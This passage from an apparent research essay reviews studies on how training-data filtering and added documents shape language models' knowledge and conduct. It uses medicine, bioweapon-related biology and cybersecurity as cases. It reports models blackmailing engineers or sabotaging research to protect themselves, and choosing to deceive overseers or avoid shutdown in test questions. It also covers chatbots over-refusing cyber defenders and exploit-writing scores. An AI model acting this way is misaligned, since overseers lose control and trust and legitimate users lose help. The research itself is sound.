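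Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token removal to the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar words, which doesn't help with toxic sentences. The neurology test fits this explanation, because token filtering makes the vocabulary of both subjects unfamiliar, so the model can't use familiarity to tell them apart.

The same account might explain the document-filtered model's trouble with refusals, since most medical words were still somewhere in its training text. They did not test this inference, but it matters here because incident reports also use familiar words. If a model has never read about a restart destroying evidence, the vocabulary of a report won't indicate that the model lacks this knowledge.

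### Hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology related to biological threats from the training text of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They had an AI model extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 research papers. A strict filter dropped every document containing two or more of these terms. That removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage, which had more scientific text. A milder version used a classifier to recheck flagged documents in the final stage and dropped only 5.0% there. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, about 550 billion.

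Even the milder filter caught many harmless documents, such as a news story about oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, both of which mentioned Covid.

The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Models can answer many of the questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported results on the other 868. They also made a version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability.

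| Test, % correct | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, exams in many subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored around ten points above chance when they could see the answer options, but did only about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. The strictly filtered model got 49% on the 405 questions that other models could answer without seeing the question.

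A test of safety judgment could easily have the same flaw. If the sound plan is usually the longer and more detailed one, a model that has never read an incident report can still pick it. Researchers would need to check how well models score when they see the plans without the incident.

Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the loss. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained terms from the list. Both models' scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them barely changed.

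These results all concern factual questions. The models had no chatbot training, so the experiment offers no evidence of what advice they would have given.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

The filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model. The filtered models had evidently learned enough language and general biology to read about a subject they had hardly seen in training.

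This suggests that retrieval can help, since a chatbot given the hospital's incident policy will probably find the right form and the filing deadline. But these questions only required a model to find an answer in the text provided. They did not test whether it could identify a policy that doesn't fit the case, or choose correctly between two that conflict. Someone also has to know which document to supply, and a ward manager who thinks the problem is a careless nurse may never ask for the file on look-alike bags.

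O'Brien and colleagues speculate that their results differ from the toxicity results because toxicity is a general tendency, whereas precise knowledge disappears when the few documents containing it are removed. They also count trying to comply with harmful requests and following a set of principles as general tendencies, but their experiment tested only knowledge.

Safety judgment involves both precise knowledge, such as how much potassium chloride is dangerous, and general tendencies, such as a readiness to stop and check before connecting a bag. If this distinction is right, a model trained without hospital files would mostly lack the precise knowledge. The ability to choose between two plausible plans is harder to classify, because it takes some facts and some sense of which facts matter.

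### Model size

Newer experiments confirm that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their specialist subjects were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The text on these subjects totaled about 1% of the size of the general corpus. Larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the subjects removed from their training, but stayed close to them on everything else.

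Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement comes from subject-specific knowledge. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and measured how well models predict text, which is not a direct measure of judgment.

The pattern also appears in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that improvement (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%), but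 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins.

The damage varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best, accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral sequences. Some other families showed almost no decline in the mutation test. A safety test that averages over many hazards could similarly show a small decline when a model has become useless on one of them.

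If filtering affects larger models more, withholding safety writing might cause today's much bigger systems to miss more than small experiments suggest. This comparison is between two models of the same size, one trained with the writing and one without. A large model trained without it can still be better at the subject than a small model trained with it.

### How much a small remainder can teach

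Organisations withhold most of their safety writing but rarely all of it, and models can sometimes learn a great deal from what is left. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the models' Spanish improved quickly. Roland and colleagues left half their training data unlabelled, so their filter missed much of the specialist text. The filtered models then predicted text in the specialist subjects about as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training.

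Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give a formula for this. They trained models on records of chess games and studied positions in which the king is in check, meaning under attack, so that the player must deal with the attack at once. The models read complete games, but the researchers trained them to predict only a fraction f of the replies to check. For models that predict the rest of the games equally well, the odds of a legal reply are

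odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) is the odds of a legal reply from a model trained on all the replies, and odds(0) is the same for a model trained on none. Suppose the first model gives a legal reply 98% of the time (odds of 49 to 1) and the second 50% of the time (1 to 1). A model trained on a tenth of the replies then has odds of 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.8 to 1, so it gives a legal reply about 85% of the time. A model trained on a hundredth of the replies gives one about 60% of the time.

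The formula closely matched the chess results without any adjustment. It also worked fairly well for a 7-billion-parameter text model trained on 30% of the statements of countries' capitals. For several other skills, it was far off until Marosi and Antal fitted it to each one, so it can't be relied on to forecast what a hospital's files would add.

The fraction in these experiments was also a representative sample, whereas the invented hospitals published mostly accidents. A model trained on their record may learn quite well what a catch looks like but still misjudge how often one happens.

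### Noticing a danger and knowing what to do

The chess models failed in almost the opposite way from the models trained without medical words. A model with no training on replies to check put about half its probability on moves that left the king in check but would otherwise have been legal, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

Yet the untrained model was fairly good at picking the best reply. Marosi and Antal looked at positions with at least two legal replies and ignored the illegal moves. Among the legal replies, the model ranked the player's actual move highest in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned from the rest of the game what a good move looks like. On a similar test, models trained only on games without checks came almost as close to fully trained ones.

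A model can therefore fail at noticing a danger, identifying it or choosing a response without failing at the others, and training without incident reports could cause any of these failures. Shown only the storeroom, the model might not notice that two bags look alike, but it might immediately suggest separate shelves if told that they do, because public writing on many other subjects explains why people keep similar things apart. A test that states the hazard in every case would miss the first problem, so some cases should leave it out.

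The failure to identify a danger is probably the hardest to spot in an answer. Public text constantly describes potassium chloride and cyberattacks as dangerous, so a model will almost certainly treat them that way. Its advice will sound careful whether or not it has identified the particular danger, as the botulism answer did. It might tell the retailer's engineer that the intrusion is serious and that the affected server should be restarted at once, even though restarting can erase evidence held in memory.

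## Models trained on different accounts of how AI behaves

The medicine and biology experiments mostly measured models' knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied the text about AI systems in models' training data and measured which actions the models then chose. Of the experiments on training text, this one comes closest to testing whether the mix of documents changes models' behavior as well as their knowledge.

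### Four versions of one corpus

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each one on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion more in midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. They trained the baseline model on unfiltered data.

The second model was pretrained on very little text about AI. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Repeats of the remaining text replaced the flagged text.

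The last two models were trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents written by other AI models. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other's described AI systems behaving well. They took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

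None of the models had chatbot training at this point, so Tice and colleagues prompted them to act as an AI assistant. They define the "alignment prior" as the distribution of good and bad behaviors that such a model draws from when prompted to play a particular character.

Each question used to estimate the alignment prior described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can build a successor that follows the goals its developers have written down, even though its own preferences may then disappear, or it can build one that follows those preferences and hide this from the people checking. In every question, the bad action would help an AI pursue its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

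Another AI model wrote the 4,174 questions from published material on AI safety. Tice and colleagues generated documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, with an average of about 2,800 in which AI behaves well and 2,800 in which it behaves badly. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

### Good examples against the removal of bad ones

The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

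| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing most writing about AI reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 points. Adding good examples reduced them by 34 to 36 points, although the added text was about a ninth the size of the removed text.

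Tice and colleagues point out that the good documents often describe an AI that considers the bad action and then decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any text about AI systems in such situations, so it probably included neither the temptation nor the arguments against it. They compare this with the finding that models trained on some toxic text are easier to detoxify.

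A model with no consistent tendency would choose the bad action half the time, so the baseline's 45% and the 51% after training on bad examples are both close to chance. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, which makes the six-point difference hard to interpret. The drop to 9% is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

The good examples also worked about as well on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular questions. But both sets of questions cover similar misconduct in the same format, so a model could do well on both by learning to pick the option that sounds better behaved. That habit would help the ward manager less, since he or she has no list of options and may be choosing between two plans that both sound responsible.

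### After post-training

All four models then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When also prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline still chose the bad action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

However, the post-training did not target this kind of misconduct. About 7% of the conversations concerned safety, and most of those involved users asking for dangerous or toxic material. Training models specifically against deceiving their overseers might close more of the gap.

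After post-training, the model that had read the bad examples chose the bad action less often than the baseline, with or without the prompt about good conduct. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about misconduct may have made that behavior easier for post-training to target. Timing also seems to matter, because some models that read the bad examples only late in training remained worse than the baseline.

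For the invented hospitals, this means a public record full of accidents may do a model little lasting harm, and might even help if post-training is good. But the hospitals' failure to publish the 940 catches is still a concern, because good examples had by far the largest effect.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects in a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Using the same collection of documents, researchers trained one version of the model on 230,000 good documents, one on 230,000 bad documents and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, with no safety training.

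The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps were smaller. On most of the seven chat tests, the version trained on the good documents and the version trained on the bad ones scored similarly, and both scored at least as high as the version trained on neither. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model carries out tasks by itself.

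One of the chat tests is fairly close to professional advice. It poses difficult trade-offs in fields such as health, engineering and law, and graders look for qualities such as concern for long-term outcomes. The version trained on bad documents did better on this test than the version trained on good ones. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that both kinds of document may draw a model's attention to possible failures, so that later training teaches good conduct more efficiently.

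That result makes it risky to assume that good examples will improve advice in general. The result may also depend on when the model was trained on them. OpenAI's researchers added the documents after pretraining and note that adding them earlier might work better. Tice and colleagues found that timing made little difference. After post-training, their model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time when good examples had appeared throughout training, and 15.2% when they had appeared only in the last 1%.

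Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. An AI model wrote each comment in the first person, considering the preceding text in light of a set of written principles. They trained some 3-billion-parameter models on the comments from the start of pretraining, and another on the same comments only in midtraining.

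The researchers tested the models on dilemmas the training had never targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. Models trained on the comments from the start made safer choices. The model trained on them only in midtraining did not improve, and neither did one trained with harmful text filtered out. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model trained on less text, and 19 points in the 3-billion-parameter one.

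The two experiments used different material and different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Late training may be enough when the test resembles the new documents, while early training matters more for unfamiliar situations. If so, a hospital that released its files after a model had finished pretraining might fix the model's advice about infusion bags but do little to improve its judgment about other hazards. Minder and colleagues also found that late comments were enough to make a model resist users' attempts to trick it into harmful answers, so the best timing depends on the behavior.

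### Reasons and stories

Training a model on examples of good conduct doesn't always help much unless the examples also explain the conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Anthropic models that, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research to protect themselves or their goals. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but its misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, misconduct fell to about 3%.

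In another set of training conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the model what to do. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier scenarios did. The quality of the answers was crucial, since misconduct was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles.

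Training a model on both documents about those principles and fictional stories of AI systems behaving well cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories described how characters reached their decisions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations that didn't involve blackmail. The benefits of training on the principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

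Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, but in the blackmail scenarios the model acted on its own and used tools. In that unfamiliar setting, it seems to have acted as its pretraining data suggested an AI would. If they are right, the mix of documents in pretraining matters most in situations that post-training rarely covers, which probably include the follow-up to a near miss on a hospital ward.

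Explanations can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same preferences among cheeses. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

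They then used the method on serious misconduct. Documents explaining how a model should behave and why, followed by examples, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one larger model and from 54% to 7% in another.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared a set of bare rules with two longer versions, one that added reasons and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions helped. One model twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules, and 2% with the reasons.

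The invented retailer's playbook forbids restarting a server because a restart in March erased evidence. A model that had read only the rule might assume it exists to avoid disrupting customers, and approve a restart at three in the morning. The real reason would be in the March incident report. Publishing procedures without the incidents behind them could therefore leave out much of what makes the procedures useful for training.

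These improvements may be narrower than the test scores suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already encountered this problem when training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test scores without reducing misconduct in separate audits. The gains from training on their advice conversations did carry over to an audit, so the problem isn't universal, but good results on one kind of incident are weak evidence about another.

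### From AI conduct to human practice

Like the best professional safety writing, Tice and colleagues' good documents describe a situation with something at stake, a tempting mistake and often the reasons for avoiding it. A near-miss report might explain why a nurse kept the wrong bag and reported it instead of quietly putting it back on the shelf. If models learn how to act from accounts like these, withholding them from training could affect the advice models give as well as the facts they learn.

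The amount of text is also more realistic than the billion incident reports that the toxicity experiments implied. Tice and colleagues' late additions used about 500 million tokens, equivalent to roughly 330,000 reports of 1,500 tokens each, which a national reporting system could plausibly collect.

Yet a model would probably learn less per token from real hospital reports. Tice and colleagues produced thousands of documents about each situation, all recommending the same kind of choice. Hospital reports cover many situations, contradict each other and often leave out the reasoning. There is also more public writing about good hospital practice than there was about AI systems behaving well, so a model trained without internal reports has much more to learn from than Tice and colleagues' baseline did.

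The difference in subject is another obstacle. The synthetic documents described how AI systems act, and the prompt told the model it was an AI system. An incident report describes nurses or engineers, so a model might learn what they do without using their conduct as a guide for its own advice.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it looks. In its experiments, researchers fine-tuned finished chatbots on short stories with only human characters. In 100 of the 6,000 stories used in one experiment, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, but never when the user stayed polite. A chatbot trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

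Models also picked up attitudes that the characters never stated. In another set of stories, a character's body language suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, but the advice about spreadsheets was equally good either way. When offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the chatbot chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after training on stories where the character seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% of the time after training on stories where the character seemed to dislike them. Incident reports could also convey attitudes without stating them as rules, such as a willingness to stop work when something looks odd.

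The stories were artificial, and the researchers tested the chatbots immediately after training them on thousands of very similar examples. A few real reports scattered through trillions of tokens would surely have a much weaker effect. But the experiments suggest which reports might matter most, because chatbots were more likely to pick up the habits of characters who resembled them. When helpful and dismissive characters had different habits, a chatbot picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Polite characters who gave help also had more influence than polite characters who asked for it (about 30% versus 20%).

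Most incident reports describe people doing their jobs, which is not much like a chatbot answering a question. The closest match in professional safety writing may be expert advice on what to do next, such as a breach investigator telling a client which weaknesses to fix, but this advice is the part of the record lawyers most often keep out of writing.

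## Cybersecurity models trained without and with security records

Most of the experiments so far used models built for research, but in cybersecurity, companies have also changed the training data for their main models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed security material from the later training of a leading model in 2026 and published the effect on one test. Alibaba and Microsoft instead trained models on their internal security records.

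### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the hazardous biology experiment. Moonshot announced it in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights, the files needed to run the model, by 4 November.

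Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general midtraining text and security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write working code that exploits the flaw. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

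The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version kept about 83% of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

So much of the ability survived partly because exploit writing depends heavily on general programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves, and test and correct its own work, all of which it also practises on harmless coding tasks. The timing of the filter probably mattered too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so the filter came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned.

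In the biology experiment, by contrast, the data was filtered from the start of pretraining, and scores fell to about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden. That test asked for specialist facts that a model could not easily learn from other text. Moonshot's result differs in both timing and subject, and its figures do not separate the effects of the two.

If the subject of the training text matters most, a model trained without professional safety writing would still learn what it could from other text and would mainly lack specifics, such as which supplier changed its labels in March.

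### What Moonshot's comparison leaves open

The published comparison covers exploit writing and gives no figures for defensive judgment, incident handling or advice. If the invented retailer's engineer asked both versions of the model whether to restart a server that may hold evidence, the exploit-writing scores would not help predict whether the filtered version would be more likely to recommend the restart or both would give the same answer.

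It is also unclear how much defensive writing the filter removed. Constantin describes the removed material as related to cyberattacks, while AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) calls it "cyber-related data", which could include playbooks and incident reports. A filter based on security vocabulary would have trouble telling accounts of attacks from accounts of how people stopped them, since both use most of the same words.

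Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 also provides little evidence about the filter's effect. False claims on Moonshot's own stress test for factual mistakes fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, but K3.1 Pro also had far more training, which could easily have outweighed a small loss caused by the filter.

Moonshot is unusually well placed to test how withholding security text affects a model's judgment during incidents, because it has trained both versions at full scale. It could give each version the opening facts of several hundred past incidents, ask what the defenders should do next, and have experienced responders grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. This would cost very little compared with the training. It wouldn't isolate the effect of incident reports, however. To do that, Moonshot would have to train a version with only those reports removed and the rest of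 the security text left in.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights more capable of cyberattacks than any model already available, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. It also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. The filter may have made the model worse at that too, because defenders and attackers both need to find the flaw first.

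### Tests by outsiders

Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested the released version alongside other models by having them attack simulated company networks in two scenarios, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026, in Russian). K3.1 Pro completed 63.2% of the tasks and K3 completed 37.6%. A DeepSeek model reached 73%, and Daybreak, a cybersecurity model that OpenAI offers only to selected partners, reached 81%.

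These results support Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is far more capable than K3 but still behind the best closed models. They don't show how the filter affected K3.1 Pro, because they include only the filtered version.

The British and American government institutes for AI testing had examined K3 in July, before K3.1 Pro existed. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated attack with 32 steps. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable US models got to step 28.5. The institutes note that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

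A test without defenders is seriously limited as a measure of safe practice because it doesn't measure how a model reacts to other people. Much of a security team's skill lies in such reactions, like noticing that an intruder has come back and deciding to stop a recovery. The exploit tests don't measure this skill either, since the model works on a piece of software and never has to weigh the consequences of shutting down a payment system.

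### Training on a company's own security records

The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba Security AGI Lab further trained Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on 5 billion tokens of security data. Some of the data was public, including articles, research papers, forum posts and code. The rest was internal company material of a kind outsiders rarely see: incident response playbooks and other guides written by experts, records from Alibaba's security products, and logs of activity on real networks and devices.

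The lab edited these records heavily before using them. It removed names and disguised internal systems. Where a specialist tool had produced almost unreadable output, such as a long list of memory addresses, the lab added an AI-written explanation of what it meant and why it mattered. It also put flawed code next to the corrected version and grouped documents about the same flaw. This is in line with the earlier findings on toxic text, where models learned more from bad examples that came with a contrast or an explanation.

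After this stage, the lab trained the model on about 300,000 example instructions and answers, then had it practise on about 120,000 harder problems, 70% of them about security. The table gives average scores on 15 security tests.

| Model | Parameters | Extra security training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XekRung | 8 billion | Alibaba's records and public text | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | None | 77.6% |
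| Qwen3 | 8 billion | None | 72.0% |
| Foundation-Sec, reasoning version | 8 billion | Public security text | 68.5% |
| Primus, reasoning version | 8 billion | Public security text | 62.9% |

XekRung gained 9 points over Qwen3 and lost less than one point on a set of 35 general tests (72.5% against 73.3%). It also beat a Llama model almost nine times its size.

XekRung's 9-point gain came from training on public security text, private records, worked examples and practice problems together, so it doesn't show how much the private records contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a version that had the same training without the private records. Alibaba tried different balances of internal and external text before settling on a mix, so the company presumably has some idea of how much the private records helped.

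Foundation-Sec, an open model from Cisco whose security text was public, is a poor substitute for that comparison. It scored 12.5 points lower than XekRung, but it started from Llama 3.1, an older model than Qwen3, and went through different later training. Foundation-Sec and Primus, which also started from Llama 3.1, both scored lower than Qwen3 with no extra security training. Alibaba's researchers credit security text with substantially improving both models' understanding of the field, but measuring that improvement requires comparing each model with its own Llama starting point. Their positions in the table reflect the choice of starting model more than the difference between public and private text.

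The tests cover threat intelligence, vulnerability analysis, security knowledge and professional certification. The last two mostly test factual knowledge, while the first two also include tasks such as identifying the type of flaw in a piece of code. None of them covers managing an incident, where the right answer may depend on what the team has already tried and who has the authority to disconnect a server. A model could have learned a great deal about managing incidents from Alibaba's playbooks without its score changing.

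Microsoft built its MAI-Cyber-1-Flash model on decades of its own security data, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The data includes trillions of signals a day from logins, devices, cloud services and networks. The model handles the 90% of vulnerability scanning tasks that are routine and leaves the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4, a more expensive OpenAI model. This division indicates that Microsoft trusts the model with routine scanning, but it doesn't show how much better the model is than a base model or how much the internal data contributed.

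Most of those signals are automatic records, so they don't include an analyst's reasons for ignoring a login. But unlike the invented hospitals' public record, they cover uneventful days as well as attacks, so a model trained on them could learn how rarely an odd login turns out to be an intruder. Alibaba's network logs may help XekRung in the same way.

### Recording experience and supplying it when needed

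A company can also supply its records through retrieval instead of training the model on them. Alibaba's researchers doubt that this is enough for security work. They argue that a general model given the right documents may recall that a type of flaw exists, but won't reason about it as an expert would unless it has been trained on the field. XekRung's lead over plain Qwen3 doesn't test this claim, because Qwen3 didn't have access to the same playbooks while it answered.

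*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report by Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, includes a comparison closer to this, though across several professions. The company's platform turns work files and interviews with experienced practitioners into records that an AI agent can use. For the evaluation, the researchers randomly chose 20 users who had given permission. From these users' 1,576 files, the platform had produced 23,024 records of individual experience and 13,113 items for use across an organisation.

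Each case record has six parts: the context, the cues the practitioner noticed, the judgment they made, the action they took, the limits on what they could do, and the outcome. If something important is missing, such as a measurement behind a diagnosis, the platform prompts somebody to find it or ask about it. The record should include details the ward's incident report may have left out, such as what made the nurse's colleague look twice at the bag.

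Some of the rules for these records address ways safety writing can mislead. A failed first attempt stays in the record even if the second solved the problem. Reviewers separate what a practitioner expected from what someone later confirmed. When two people remember an event differently, both accounts stay in the record. Reviewers also don't treat a habit as a requirement just because people repeat it, or automatically drop knowledge because it appears only once.

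One of the 20 practitioners mediates disputes over workplace injuries. The records cover how to assess an injury, calculate compensation and check an agreement, and which evidence each step needs, such as medical and attendance records. They also explain that a mediator can't replace a court's decision and has to refer unresolved disputes to arbitration or litigation. These limits are the same kind of knowledge as the retailer's rule that an engineer needs the head of operations to agree before disconnecting the payment database. Both concern who may act and when to hand over, which isn't easy to infer from a description of the incident.

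The researchers then asked three agents 177 professional questions. One used only its base model, one could also search the practitioners' raw files, and one used the platform's organised records and step-by-step procedures.

| What the agent could use | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 70.63 | |
| Search of the raw files | 79.75 | 9.12 |
| Organised records and procedures | 89.58 | 9.83 |

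Giving the agent the files helped, and organising them helped about as much again. Organising them improved the score on all seven qualities the researchers graded. If that holds up, a hospital that connects a chatbot to its folder of incident reports without organising them may get only about half of the available benefit.

The second gain warrants caution. The platform's developer ran the evaluation, and the platform itself produced the scores. The 177 questions were spread over 20 practitioners, so each person's result rests on about nine questions. The third agent also differed from the second in several ways at once. Its records were in a new format, and it came with ready-made procedures and reviewed conditions for using the records. If the grading rewards answers that state their conditions and limits, an agent whose records list these has an advantage that may not lead to better decisions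 at work.

Even so, these questions come closer to testing judgment than XekRung's exams do. The first gain is easier to believe because plain document search is a simple change. It also fits the biology experiment, in which models with little training on a subject could use an abstract placed in the prompt. The 9 points here and the 9 points for XekRung are on different scales, so they don't show that retrieval works as well as training.

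### Who ends up with the knowledge

When a document is missing from public training text, the company that owns it can still train a model on it, as Alibaba did, or let a model search it. A ward manager who asks an ordinary chatbot about a mislabelled bag might therefore get worse advice than a colleague at a large hospital group whose own system can search ten years of near-miss records, even if both use the same underlying model.

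This favours organisations that see many incidents. A security company handles attacks on thousands of customers, so its records may cover a mistake that any one customer makes once in a decade. A small hospital can search its own files just as easily, but they may contain nothing about the bag in question. Kupas's method has the same limit, because it only organises experience people already have.

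Cost and confidentiality are smaller obstacles than they used to be. Alibaba's researchers note that organisations often can't send incident logs to an outside company's model, which is one reason they built a model small enough to run on site. A hospital could likewise run an open model on its own machines and keep its reports in-house. It would still need people to organise the records and keep them current, and its lawyers would have to check that this use doesn't weaken the reports' legal protection.

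The legal problem is harder for companies that fear lawsuits, because many breach lawyers tell investigators not to write something close to a searchable collection of past mistakes and the reasons for each decision. The companies with the most embarrassing incidents therefore have the strongest reason not to build such a collection, and their private models would lack the same cases as public models.

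Industry bodies such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations or a patient safety organisation could, without publishing anything, let members query a model that searches the pooled records under their existing confidentiality rules. A plant with few incidents of its own could then learn from incidents at other plants. People outside the membership, including most researchers and anyone using a public chatbot, would not benefit.

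In cybersecurity the split could favour attackers. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, which wrote a working exploit for four in five of Moonshot's test cases even after the filter. It could do so largely because ordinary code is public and plentiful. Accounts of how experienced teams handled intrusions are much scarcer, and the best collections belong to companies that sell protection. Open models help defenders too, and the head of Vals told reporters that their low cost gives security teams a reason to use them. K-News reports that criminals often prefer older models that are cheaper and easier to use, and that experts disagree about how much AI has changed the threat. But a small firm that uses an open model to find flaws in its software may still have no good source of advice on how to respond to an intrusion.

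## Mistakes in risk judgment by current models

A small firm that asks a model for help responding to an intrusion may get poor advice even if the model has learned what to do. Post-training may have taught the model to refuse, or the model may give good advice when working alone but poor advice under a deadline or as part of a team. Researchers can often separate these causes by changing the wording or the setting while keeping the model the same. If the answer improves, the model had already learned what it needed, so gaps in the training text are unlikely to be the main cause.

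### Refusing to help defenders

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, US student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 chatbot requests from defenders in the competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if answers too vague to act on are counted as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

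| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
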